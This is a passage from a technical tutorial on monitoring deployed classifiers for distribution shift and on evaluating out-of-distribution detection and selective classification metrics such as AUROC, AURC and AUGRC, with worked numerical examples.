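2. Summarise each case, for example by its MSP or its feature vector.
3. Compute a test statistic that compares the window with reference data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, for instance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 15% of reference photographs have an MSP below 0.8 and 40% of the recent ones do, the distance is at least 0.25.
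4. Compare the statistic with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it is higher.

A long window can reveal a smaller change, but it takes longer to fill with changed data. After a lamp fails and the clinic takes twenty more photographs, the bad ones make up 20% of a window of 100 but only 4% of a window of 500. The choice of summary matters as much as the window length, because a test on MSP can't detect a fault that doesn't change MSP, however long the clinic waits.

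### What repeated tests do to a p-value

If the last step uses a p-value, the probability that unchanged data would give a statistic at least this large, the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. With a limit of 0.001, a single test has one chance in a thousand of a false alarm, but the monitor runs a new test whenever a photograph arrives. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show how fast the chance of an error grows with repeated use of a standard lower bound on an average. Computed once, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

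Consecutive windows of 100 photographs share 99 of them, so their statistics are nearly identical and the tests are not independent. False alarms therefore come in clusters with long quiet periods between them, and the first one takes much longer to arrive than the roughly 1,000 photographs one would expect if the tests were independent.

Cobb and Van Looveren measured how much longer than expected it takes for a false alarm to occur. They simulated streams of random numbers whose distribution never changed, compared each window with 3,000 reference values and set the limit at 0.001, which should give a mean time to a false alarm of 1,000 observations. The actual mean was 11 times as long with a window of 100 and 72 times as long with a window of 500.

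The clinic gets fewer false alarms because the monitor uses a much stricter threshold than the clinic asked for. If the clinic was willing to check the equipment for a false alarm once every 1,000 photographs, and the monitor raises one only every 72,000, then without anyone knowing, the monitor is detecting real faults later than it could or missing them.

A better method is to simulate the whole monitor. The engineer draws artificial streams from held-out reference data, runs all four steps on them and adjusts the threshold until false alarms come as often as the clinic can tolerate. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend varying the threshold over time so that the chance of a false alarm stays the same at every time step. Drawing cases at random removes the bursts found in real video, so an engineer who monitors a camera should simulate with whole recordings rather than shuffled frames.

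### Three requirements that researchers overlook

Cobb and Van Looveren consider three requirements neglected, the first of which is knowing how the monitor behaves when nothing changes. Another is that the operator shouldn't have to guess in advance where a change will appear. This is hard to achieve for photographs, because distances between raw pixels mean little and a classifier's features may have discarded the information that changes.

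They suggest learning the comparison from the data. The engineer trains a second classifier on part of the stream to tell recent photographs from reference ones, then tests it on photographs it hasn't seen. If it does clearly better than chance, the two groups differ. The engineer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to compare colour, sharpness or anything else. Photographs used for training can't also be used for the test, which adds delay. In 2022, Cobb and Van Looveren knew of no work that had adapted the idea to streams.

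The remaining requirement is control over which changes trigger an alarm. In the clinic, the mix of ages varies a lot during the day. This does no harm because the model learned from patients of all ages. But a window of morning patients still differs from the reference data, so even a perfectly calibrated monitor would raise an alarm every morning.

Cobb and Van Looveren solve this by treating age as a context variable and looking only for differences that age can't explain. For example, suppose the average MSP is 0.80 for patients over 60 and 0.90 for younger ones. Older patients make up 40% of the reference data, so the overall average is 0.86. If they make up 70% of the morning's patients, the average falls to 0.83. A plain comparison shows a drop of 0.03. Reweighting the reference data to the morning's ages also gives 0.83, so age explains the whole drop and the monitor raises no alarm.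 If a lamp fails and lowers every MSP by 0.05, the morning average is 0.78 against an expected 0.83, and the monitor can detect the fault.

Choosing the context means judging which changes are harmless, and that judgement can be wrong. If the model makes more mistakes on older patients and the clinic starts to see many more older patients, the total number of mistakes rises, but a monitor that treats changes in age as harmless will not raise an alarm.

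### Raising an alarm only when errors increase

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid having to list the harmless changes by monitoring the harm itself. The operator chooses a loss with a fixed range, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $R_0$ be the average loss on the original distribution and $\bar{R}_t$ the average expected loss over the first $t$ live cases. The monitor should raise an alarm only if $\bar{R}_t$ exceeds $R_0 + \varepsilon$. Neither quantity is known exactly, so the method works with bounds:

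1. From labelled data collected before deployment, compute an upper bound $U$ that is at least $R_0$ with probability $1-\delta_S$.
2. From live labels, compute a lower bound $L_t$ after each case. With probability $1-\delta_T$, it stays at or below $\bar{R}_t$ at every time $t$, not just at one chosen in advance.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the true loss is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only when one of the bounds is wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, even if the operator checks after every case for years. The guarantee requires independent cases, but their distribution may drift in any way.

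Suppose the reserve's classifier has an error rate of 10% on labelled photographs, with an upper bound of 12%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live error rate passes 17%, the sum of the upper bound and the tolerance. If the live error rate is 25% from the start, the alarm comes once there are enough labels to put the lower bound within 8 points of the observed rate.

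In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on damaged ones. Of the three kinds of damage, only moving the digit within the image consistently increased the errors enough for an alarm, although it looks the least serious to a person. They also tried conformal test martingales on simulated slow drifts. These martingales accumulate evidence that the data no longer come from one fixed distribution, and they behaved much the same whether or not the drift was harmful.

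The average $\bar{R}_t$ includes every case since the start, so the longer the classifier has worked well, the longer the detection delay when its error rate rises. If it has labelled 10,000 photographs with an error rate of 10% and the rate then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't pass 15% until another 3,333 photographs have arrived, even if every error is known. After 100,000 photographs at the 10% error rate, it takes 33,333.

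Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does, so that old photographs no longer dilute the new errors. The operator gives up the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the mean time to a false alarm is still at least $1/\delta$. Guaranteeing a mean of at least 10,000 cases therefore requires a $\delta$ of 0.0001 for each test. This tradeoff is usually sensible for a monitor that runs indefinitely. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also describes longer delays as a common consequence of limiting the chance of a false alarm instead of its average timing.

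### Replacing the labels with estimated errors

The live labels may arrive late, but the method can't do without them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with the output of a second model, trained on labelled data to predict how large the main model's error will be on a given input. They don't trust the size of these estimates, only their rough order:

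1. On labelled data, choose a cut-off for the true error that separates "high" from "low", and a cut-off for the estimated error above which the monitor flags a case.
2. Search for the pair of cut-offs that flags the largest share of the high-error cases while at most 20% of the flags are wrong.
3. In deployment, track the share of flagged cases, and subtract the share that was wrongly flagged in the labelled data.
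4. Raise an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the share of high-error cases before deployment, plus a tolerance. A more sensitive version compares it only with the high-error cases that the monitor had flagged, and this is the version in the main experiments.

For example, suppose the monitor flags 10% of the labelled cases, 8% with high errors and 2% by mistake. If it later flags 18% of live cases, it estimates that at least 16% have high errors, twice the earlier 8%. This estimate is valid only if wrongly flagged cases still make up no more than 2% of all live cases, which nobody can check without labels.

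Amoukou and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that tracks the average estimated error. They built thousands of artificial shifts from four datasets by leaving certain groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. They also used US census data, applying models trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 to other states and years.

| Test | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
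|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Cut-offs | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| Census data | Cut-offs | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census data | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

The cut-offs worked even though the error estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors on the artificial data. On the census data, alarms came 427 cases after the shift on average, and the monitor missed more than half of the harmful shifts. The two methods are also hard to compare directly on the artificial shifts, because a shift counted as harmful if the same method detected it with true labels. This gave 2,971 harmful shifts for the cut-offs and 1,218 for the average.

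Under a shift, the error estimator can fail in the same two ways as ATC, the label-free estimate of accuracy. If a new lens raises wrong flags from 2% to 10% of all cases, the share of flagged cases again rises to 18%, and the monitor reports a doubling of high errors that hasn't happened. If the estimator misses the new errors, as it might with badgers, the share stays at 10% and the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so it doesn't cover such misses. No estimator based on inputs could detect the lender's problem.

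Amoukou and colleagues checked their assumption on both sets of shifts, and it held only about half the time. In the other half, the share of wrongly flagged cases usually grew by less than one percentage point. They consider this small compared with their limit of 20%, but that limit is a share of the flags, while the growth is a share of all cases. In the example, one extra point would raise the wrong flags from 2% to 3% of all cases, a 50% increase. An operator who knew that the growth would not exceed one point could restore the guarantee by adding a point to the tolerance.

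*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tries weaker assumptions for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled live data. It uses 1 − MSP instead of a separate error estimator. Its guarantee allows wrong flags to increase as long as missed errors offset the increase. ATC relies on a similar balance, and a shift can upset both in the same way.

As in an audit of live cases, a few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label most of the stream and a small hand-labelled sample to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose a classifier's error rate on 1,000 photographs is 12% when measured against the artificial labels. On 50 others that a ranger has checked, it is 14% against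 the artificial labels and 20% against the true ones. Adding that 6-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 18%. This estimate is right on average however bad the artificial labels are, although bad ones make it noisier. The method also keeps Podkopaev and Ramdas's limit on false alarms.

### Does a better ranking give a faster alarm?

OOD-RL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, measures delay alongside AUROC and FPR95. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, a trained agent lands a simulated spacecraft by firing its engines. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault starts at step 166. Five of the nine faults affect the recorded sensor readings: noise, missing values, values shuffled in time, a sudden jump and a lag. In the other four, which affect the craft itself, an engine command sticks or the craft's movements become exaggerated, either at once, gradually or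 only when the main engine fires.

They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs with each of the nine faults. The table shows the results averaged over the faults. FPR95 here is the false alarm rate when the miss rate is fixed at 5%.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
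| Time-series features | Statistics of a moving window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state is | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among predictive models | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the mean | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
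| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

AUROC and FPR95 rank the detectors in almost the same order, but their order by detection delay is different. PEDM is the best by both measures and the slowest to raise an alarm. When the craft's movements were exaggerated from the start of the fault, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27. Only 334 steps remain after the fault begins, and runs without an alarm were counted as 334, so PEDM must often have raised no alarm.

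PEDM's slow detection is mostly due to how the thresholds were set. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score it gave to any held-out normal step, and most of the other detectors' thresholds at a high percentile of normal scores. During a fault, PEDM's scores were usually higher than at the same point in a normal run, but not higher than that maximum. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms, so the table doesn't show that PEDM is inherently slow. A fair comparison of delays would require setting all eight detectors to the same mean time to a false alarm.

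A detector can have a short delay without distinguishing faulty data from normal data, because a detector that raises alarms at random will also raise one soon after a fault. When movements were exaggerated only while the main engine fired, CUSUM was the fastest, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

The spacecraft has the same problem as the clinic with its morning patients, because its state changes during every normal landing. When Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901. The same comparison gave 0.812 on runs with no fault, because the detector's score tends to rise late in any landing. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, which lowered the AUROC to 0.539. The results come from one simulated craft and one trained agent,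 so the detectors may rank differently on other systems, but the check on fault-free runs is easy to repeat on any stream with a daily or seasonal pattern.

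## Comparing scores across thresholds

Researchers who develop a score rarely know who will use it. One reserve can tolerate false alarms on 1% of its photographs and another on 20%, so a comparison at one threshold may not hold for both. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore recommend averaging over all thresholds to compare methods, and using a fixed threshold to judge a particular application. An operator who looks only at the average can easily pick a score that performs worse than another at the threshold they need.

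Suppose score A ranks 80% of unknown animals below every known one, and the other 20% have scores distributed like those of known animals. Score B ranks 80% of known animals above every unknown one, and the other 20% have scores distributed like those of unknown animals. Both have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Misses at 1% false alarms | 19.8% | 95% |
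| Misses at 5% false alarms | 19% | 75% |
| Misses at 20% false alarms | 16% | 0% |
| False alarms at 5% misses | 75% | 19% |

A reserve with one busy ranger needs score A, while an operator who can check a fifth of the ordinary cases should choose score B, which misses nothing at that false-alarm rate. The two versions of FPR95, in the third and last rows, rank the scores in opposite orders.

Averaging selective risk over coverage hides the same kind of difference. In one experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a method that did best when the system kept 50–70% of cases had a good average but was worse than its rivals at 80%.

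### Should a measure reward a wide gap between scores?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is also 100% when every unknown animal scores barely higher than every known one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that such a detector is risky because a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is for scores between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a less familiar input. If $\mathrm{FA}(\theta)$ and $\mathrm{M}(\theta)$ are the false alarm and miss rates at threshold $\theta$, then

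$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{FA}(\theta)\,d\theta + \int_0^1 \mathrm{M}(\theta)\,d\theta\right).$$

A lower AUTC is better, and a detector that gives ID and OOD inputs the same distribution of scores has an AUTC of 50%. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors simulated three detectors that each had an AUROC of 100% but had AUTCs of 5.2%, 29.5% and 42.7%.

The formula is simpler than it looks. A photograph with a score of 0.3 is above the threshold for 30% of the possible thresholds, so the first integral is just the mean score of the ID inputs. In the same way, the second is 1 minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. This gives

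$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\text{mean OOD score} - \text{mean ID score})\big).$$

AUTC therefore measures only the gap between two averages, and that gap depends on how the engineer scales the score. For example, if two known animals score 0.40 and 0.44 and two unknown ones score 0.50 and 0.54, the gap is 0.10 and AUTC is 0.45. Stretching the scale linearly so that 0.40 becomes 0 and 0.54 becomes 1 changes the scores to 0, 0.29, 0.71 and 1, and AUTC falls to 0.14. The monitor is no better than before, because a threshold of 0.47 on the old scale becomes 0.5 on the new one and flags the same two animals.

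The wider gap doesn't make the monitor more robust either. If a new lens raises every original score by 0.05, the second known animal moves to 0.49 and causes a false alarm. The same change is 0.36 on the stretched scale, which again puts that animal above the threshold. A wide gap helps only with disturbances of a fixed size on the final scale, such as rounding to one decimal place or the error from setting the threshold by eye.

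Energy and Mahalanobis distance have no upper limit, so an engineer has to rescale them to between 0 and 1 before computing AUTC. Suppose the mean distance is 10 for known animals and 60 for unknown ones, and the engineer divides by the largest distance in the test set, 100. AUTC is then 0.25. If one more photograph has a distance of 1,000, dividing by that number raises AUTC to about 0.475, although the other photographs' distances have not changed.

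*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) helps explain the assumptions behind AUTC and AUROC. If an operator picks a threshold at random from the score's scale, the expected loss is the mean absolute error, which equals AUTC when ID and OOD inputs have equal weight. If the operator instead randomly picks what share of cases to flag, the expected loss depends on AUROC. Most operators do neither, but one who sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar photographs is choosing a rate, and stretching the score's scale does not affect that choice.

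Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors acknowledge the sensitivity to scaling, and their results show that it can matter. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs.

| OOD images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
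| House numbers | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% |
| House numbers | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many OOD images. AUTC depends on how a score is scaled, which is a flaw when comparing different scores. It is more useful when the scale is fixed in advance and the operator has to choose a threshold on it.

The same paper makes a more important recommendation that the table also supports, to use one threshold for all OOD datasets. Researchers often choose a separate threshold for each dataset, but in deployment no one can know which kind of OOD input will come next. With a single threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of one dataset and 50.9% of the other.

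*Bounded AUKS* (Zhang and Du, 2026) proposes a newer measure that averages the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate over a limited range of thresholds, leaving out those that nobody would use. The range starts somewhat above the median score of normal cases and ends near the threshold at which about 1% of them would be false alarms. Both limits move with the scores, so linear rescaling no longer changes the result, although nonlinear rescaling still does. An evaluator can measure a false alarm rate from normal cases alone, and so could instead average over false alarm rates between, say, 0.5% and 5%, which no rescaling would affect. Zhang and Du reject limits stated as false alarm rates because they mistakenly believe that these require labelled anomalies.

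### Five requirements for measuring selective classification

AUTC also ignores whether the model labels familiar inputs correctly, as *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, points out. Traub and colleagues list five requirements for a measure that averages over thresholds in selective classification, the task of accepting some predictions and rejecting others:

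1. It should depend both on the accuracy of the classifier and on how well the score ranks wrong predictions below right ones.
2. If one of these improves and the other stays the same, the measure should improve.
3. It should judge a ranking by how far it is from the ideal order, as AUROC does.
4. It should work with any score, including one that doesn't come from the classifier.
5. It should work with any definition of error, so that some mistakes can count more than others.

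AUROC for detecting wrong predictions fails the first requirement because it does not measure the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with 60% accuracy can have the same AUROC as one with 99% accuracy.

The most common measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Sort $N$ test cases from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. AURC is the selective risk when the system accepts the first $k$ cases, averaged over all values of $k$:

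$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right)$$

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the total number of cases instead of the number accepted. They call the result the generalised risk, and its average is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right)$$

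The generalised risk is the same quantity as the residual hazard in the section on choosing a threshold.

With five predictions and one error, AURC depends much more on whether the error comes first:

| Place of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Moving the error from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.20, while moving it from fourth to fifth lowers it by only 0.05. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.04, because each corrects the order of one pair.

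The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as an average in which each error has the weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit as $G$ approaches 1. In AUGRC the weight is $G$, so it rises only from 0.5 to 0.99 between the same two positions.

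This can make AURC improve when the whole system gets worse. Suppose one classifier makes ten predictions and gets only its most confident and least confident ones wrong. Another gets three of ten wrong, those ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by confidence. The second classifier has lower accuracy (70% against 80%) and a lower AUROC for ranking its errors (0.43 against 0.50), yet its AURC is better (0.259 against 0.303). Its AUGRC is worse (0.18 against 0.11), which satisfies the second requirement.

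Confident errors can be more harmful than others. A hospital that automates only its most confident 10% of cases should care more about errors among those cases than about errors in the middle of the ranking. But much of the weight in AURC comes from thresholds at which the system accepts very few cases, and hardly anyone would use those thresholds. A measure can also give extra weight to harmful errors directly. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems whose errors have the same places in the ranking can have the same AURC even if one system's errors are more harmful. AURC and AUGRC can reflect harm only if the evaluator replaces the 0/1 error values with a suitable loss.

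Traub and colleagues found a real example of the problem on CIFAR-10. One system was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, but had a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors on the test images, four very confident ones accounted for most of the difference in AURC. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the test set.

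In a benchmark of six datasets and 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable across 500 resamplings of the test data, so chance probably doesn't explain the change. However, each measure was also used to choose some of the training settings, which may account for part of it. The benchmark shows that the choice of measure matters in practice, but the case for AUGRC rests on the requirements.

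AUGRC still can't tell an operator which score to use at a particular threshold. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy $a$,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \frac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For a fixed classifier, AUGRC varies only with AUROC, so the two metrics rank scores the same way. If scores A and B ranked the errors of one classifier, they would have the same AUGRC despite their very different results at 1% false alarms. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant.

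### Measuring two scores together

AURC and AUGRC are defined for a single score that decides whether to accept a case. Li and colleagues' monitor has separate thresholds for OOD inputs and misclassifications, so they extend F1 and AURC to it.

DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", combines precision and recall:

- Precision is the share of accepted cases that are ID inputs with the right label.
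- Recall is the share of all ID inputs that the monitor accepts with the right label.

F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. For DS-AURC, the evaluator finds the pair with the lowest selective risk at each level of ID coverage and averages those risks.

Li and colleagues combined MSP with 18 other scores. The table compares MSP alone with the best combination for each measure and kind of OOD data.

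| Test data | F1, MSP alone | DS-F1, best pair | AURC, MSP alone | DS-AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 67.42% | 67.67% | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 57.03% | 59.16% | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 70.55% | 70.70% | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet, far OOD | 79.05% | 79.60% | 0.098 | 0.077 |

Adding a second score lowered the average risk by 15% and 21% on far OOD data, but by only 3% and 6% on near OOD data. Even these gains are optimistic, because the best second score differs from column to column and the measures use thresholds chosen with the test labels.

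Li and colleagues also chose thresholds beforehand, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and then tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD data. The two scores together had an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the pair would have reached 31.9%. Using the CIFAR-10 thresholds lowered F1 by 5.9 points, about five times the 1.1 points gained by adding the second score. DS-F1 is the 31.9% figure, so it does not include this loss.

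Two choices in the definitions affect which monitors score well. The first is to count every accepted OOD input as a failure, even if the model labels it correctly. This is harmless if the OOD inputs belong to new classes, as they were meant to in these experiments. But suppose a reserve's monitor accepts 830 photographs from the usual cameras, 30 of them mislabelled, and 200 from the snowy camera, 20 of them mislabelled. The actual error rate is 50/1,030, or 4.9%. If the evaluator treats the snowy photographs as OOD, the selective risk is 230/1,030, or 22.3%. An engineer using DS-AURC would then choose a monitor that rejects correctly labelled photographs of deer. Averly and Chao avoid this by labelling each input according to whether the model's prediction is right.

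The other choice is to take recall over all ID inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Even a perfect monitor can't accept those with the right label. The CIFAR-100 network has an accuracy of 77.3%, so a perfect monitor would give it an F1 of 87.2%, which is a fairer benchmark than 100% for its actual F1 of 67.7%. Counting the misclassified inputs makes sense when comparing whole systems, because a more accurate classifier should get credit. It is less suitable for choosing a monitor for an existing classifier, and it can favour a looser threshold. For example, if a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 known animals correctly, accepting 850 right and 112 bad predictions gives a slightly higher F1 than accepting 800 right and 50 bad ones. If recall covers only the 900, the stricter threshold gives the higher F1.

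F1 also depends on how many OOD inputs the evaluator includes. A monitor that accepts 800 correct predictions, 30 incorrect ones and 20 of 100 OOD inputs has an F1 of 86.5%. With 1,000 OOD inputs and the same miss rate, it accepts 200 of them and F1 falls to 78.8%.

### Objects that never receive a score

All these measures require a score for every case, but an object detector, which draws and labels boxes around objects, can leave a case without one. If it doesn't draw a box around a camel on the road, the monitor has nothing to score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that AUROC and FPR95 don't count these missed objects, because evaluators compute both measures only from the boxes the detector draws.

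In the standard benchmark, a detector trained on road scenes drew no box in 59% of the images in one OOD set. Suppose 100 images each contain one unknown animal, the detector draws a box around 41 of the animals, and the monitor flags 39 of those boxes. The monitor's benchmark score would be 95%, the share of OOD boxes it flagged, although the system recognized only 39% of the animals as unknown.

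The benchmark also counted every box on an OOD image as a mistake, even though some of these images contained people, a class the detector had been trained on and labelled correctly. Montoya and colleagues removed such images and added measures based on the true positions of the unknown objects, including the share of these objects that the system finds and marks as unknown and the share that it labels as a familiar class.

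On average, systems found about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled the training classes. For the least similar objects, most kinds of score found about 3%, and those based on internal features found about 9%. In image classification, unfamiliar classes are usually easier to detect when they are less similar to the training classes, but here the object detectors tended not to detect the least similar objects at all, and more often labelled the similar ones as familiar classes. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between the groups. Similarity may not explain the whole difference in detection rates, because the least similar objects were all tested on detectors trained on road scenes, while the other groups were tested on detectors trained on everyday objects.

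The new measures need complete labels, because a system gets no credit for finding an unknown object that nobody marked in the test image. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these measures alongside AUROC and FPR95. The results also depend on the detector's confidence threshold, since lowering it produces more boxes for the monitor to evaluate.

### What to report

An operator needs enough detail to predict what a monitor will do at a threshold that suits the deployment. A useful report states:

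1. which cases count as failures, and how many of each kind the test contained;
2. the classifier's accuracy, overall and on difficult groups;
3. the threshold, and the data used to set it;
4. false alarms and misses at that threshold and a few others, separately for each kind of failure;
5. coverage and selective risk at the same thresholds;
6. how many cases or objects received no score;
7. how uncertain the figures are.

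If a model is right on a share $p$ of cases and the system accepts a share $c$, no score can raise the accuracy of the accepted predictions above $p/c$. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on patients with very rare diseases, and none put the correct diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. A hospital that accepted 10% of a model's diagnoses could therefore reach at most 46% accuracy on them. Jiang, Fu and colleagues also prove that an operator can't tell which of two scores would select more correct answers from their values on unlabelled cases alone, so choosing between them requires some labels.

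Some operators start from a required coverage and others from a maximum risk, so it helps to report results in more than one form. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, sets a target risk, reports the coverage that each score allows, and checks on separate data that the actual risk stays within the target. When cases have the same score, *ShiftGuard* also averages over all their possible orders so that AURC doesn't depend on the order of the files on disk.

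A small test set leaves the miss rate uncertain. If a monitor catches all 100 unknown animals in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 3%. Mittag and colleagues note that AUROC doesn't show whether an alarm comes in time to be useful, so for a data stream the report should also give the mean time to a false alarm and the detection delay.

For example, suppose the reserve sets its MSP threshold on summer photographs and tests it on 10,000 others from all seasons. Of these, 9,310 show known animals that are labelled correctly, 490 show known animals that are labelled wrongly and 200 show unknown animals. The monitor flags 8% of the correct predictions. It misses 40% of the wrong labels and 45% (±7 percentage points) of the unknown animals. Coverage is 88.5% and selective risk is 3.2%. A second reserve, where 10% of the animals are unknown, can use these rates, but not an AUROC or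 an AURC, to calculate that its selective risk would be about 7.4%, provided that its animals and cameras are similar.
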